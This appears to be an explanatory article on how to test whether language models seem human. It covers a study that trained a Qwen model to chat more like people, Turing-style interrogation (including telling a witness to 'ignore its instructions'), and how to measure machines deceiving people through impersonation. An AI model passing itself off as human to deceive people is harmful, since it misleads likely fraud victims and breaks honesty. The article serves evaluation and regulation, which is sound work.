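Language models played invented patients in the training conversations, and the researchers taught seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Sixty-nine people playing doctors then chatted with two of three chatbots side by side and said which seemed more human, with partial credit for uncertain answers. A trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B earned 61.8 per cent of the available points, the untrained version 53.6 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 34.3 per cent. Only 108 of the 326 comparisons set the trained version against the untrained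 one, and no human patients took part. The result is evidence that training made the model seem slightly more human, but doesn't show that it could pass as human.

Training mainly changed the model's style, with the largest shift towards brief, casual replies. Of the 55 participants who explained their judgements, 22 mentioned brevity. A developer who trains on this score may get a model that chats more like a person but whose risk-taking and trust in strangers are still quite different from a person's. Hasan and colleagues also acknowledge that others could use the method to train models for impersonation, and that they cannot directly prevent this.

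### What only conversation captures

An interrogator can find faults that nobody had listed, whereas a benchmark covers only the effects its builders chose, and HAL's score covers only traits that appeared in old transcripts. If a witness claims to have grown up in Leeds, the interrogator can ask about the buses, return ten minutes later to a detail that didn't fit, and then tell the witness to ignore its instructions. Few interrogators question this skilfully, but the format allows it. HumanStudy-Bench has no opponent who looks for weaknesses in a simulated participant and adapts to its answers.

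Interrogators could also ask questions from experiments, such as the disease problem, but one witness's answer cannot show a framing effect. The tester would have to ask many witnesses and combine their answers, and the rest of the conversation would then add little.

Testing whether a machine deceives people also requires human participants. In the usual three-party game, interrogators know that one witness is a machine and can compare it with a real person. Fraud victims usually have neither advantage, so a two-party test on people who don't expect a machine would be more realistic. The tester would also need to measure how often participants accept real people as human, and tell participants the truth afterwards.

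The 50 per cent pass mark is also irrelevant here. A machine that convinced only 20 per cent of the people it contacted would fail every version of the Turing test, but it would still deceive 200 people out of every 1,000.

### Matching the test to the question

Choosing a test is easiest when the tester knows what the machine will do and whose behaviour matters. Someone simulating a survey needs a replication test, but Liu and colleagues warn against relying on benchmark scores alone for decisions in areas such as health, hiring or public policy. They call for checking the model against human data from the intended setting. They also recommend a separate test for stereotypes, because demographic details and life stories may lead a model to caricature the people it represents, and a high score would not rule this out.

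Some uses need both kinds of test. Simulated patients for medical students to practise on, for example, should talk like people, but they should also misunderstand risks and withhold information as real patients do. Training on HAL's score addresses only the first requirement.

| Who is asking, and what | Suitable test | What to measure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher: would simulated participants give the right result in my survey experiment? | Replication tests on similar experiments, with controls against contamination, then a small human pilot | Direction and size of each effect, with margins of error | Effects unlike those tested |
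| A regulator: could this machine impersonate people? | Live conversations with people like the likely victims, preferably without warning | Share deceived, and share who accept a real person | Longer deceptions and other groups of victims |
| A developer: why does my voice assistant sound artificial? | A speech test with separate ratings of voice, emotion and manner | Ratings from people who don't know which speakers are machines | Whether users want a more human-like assistant |
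| A cognitive scientist: does the model reach its answers as people do? | Replication tests that also record the steps, repeated on altered tasks | Order of choices, patterns of error and response to each alteration | Whether a different process could produce the same patterns |
| A medical school: is this simulated patient good practice for students? | A conversational test and replication tests on patients' decisions | How often students find the patient convincing, and how its decisions compare with real patients' | Whether practice with it improves students' work with real patients |
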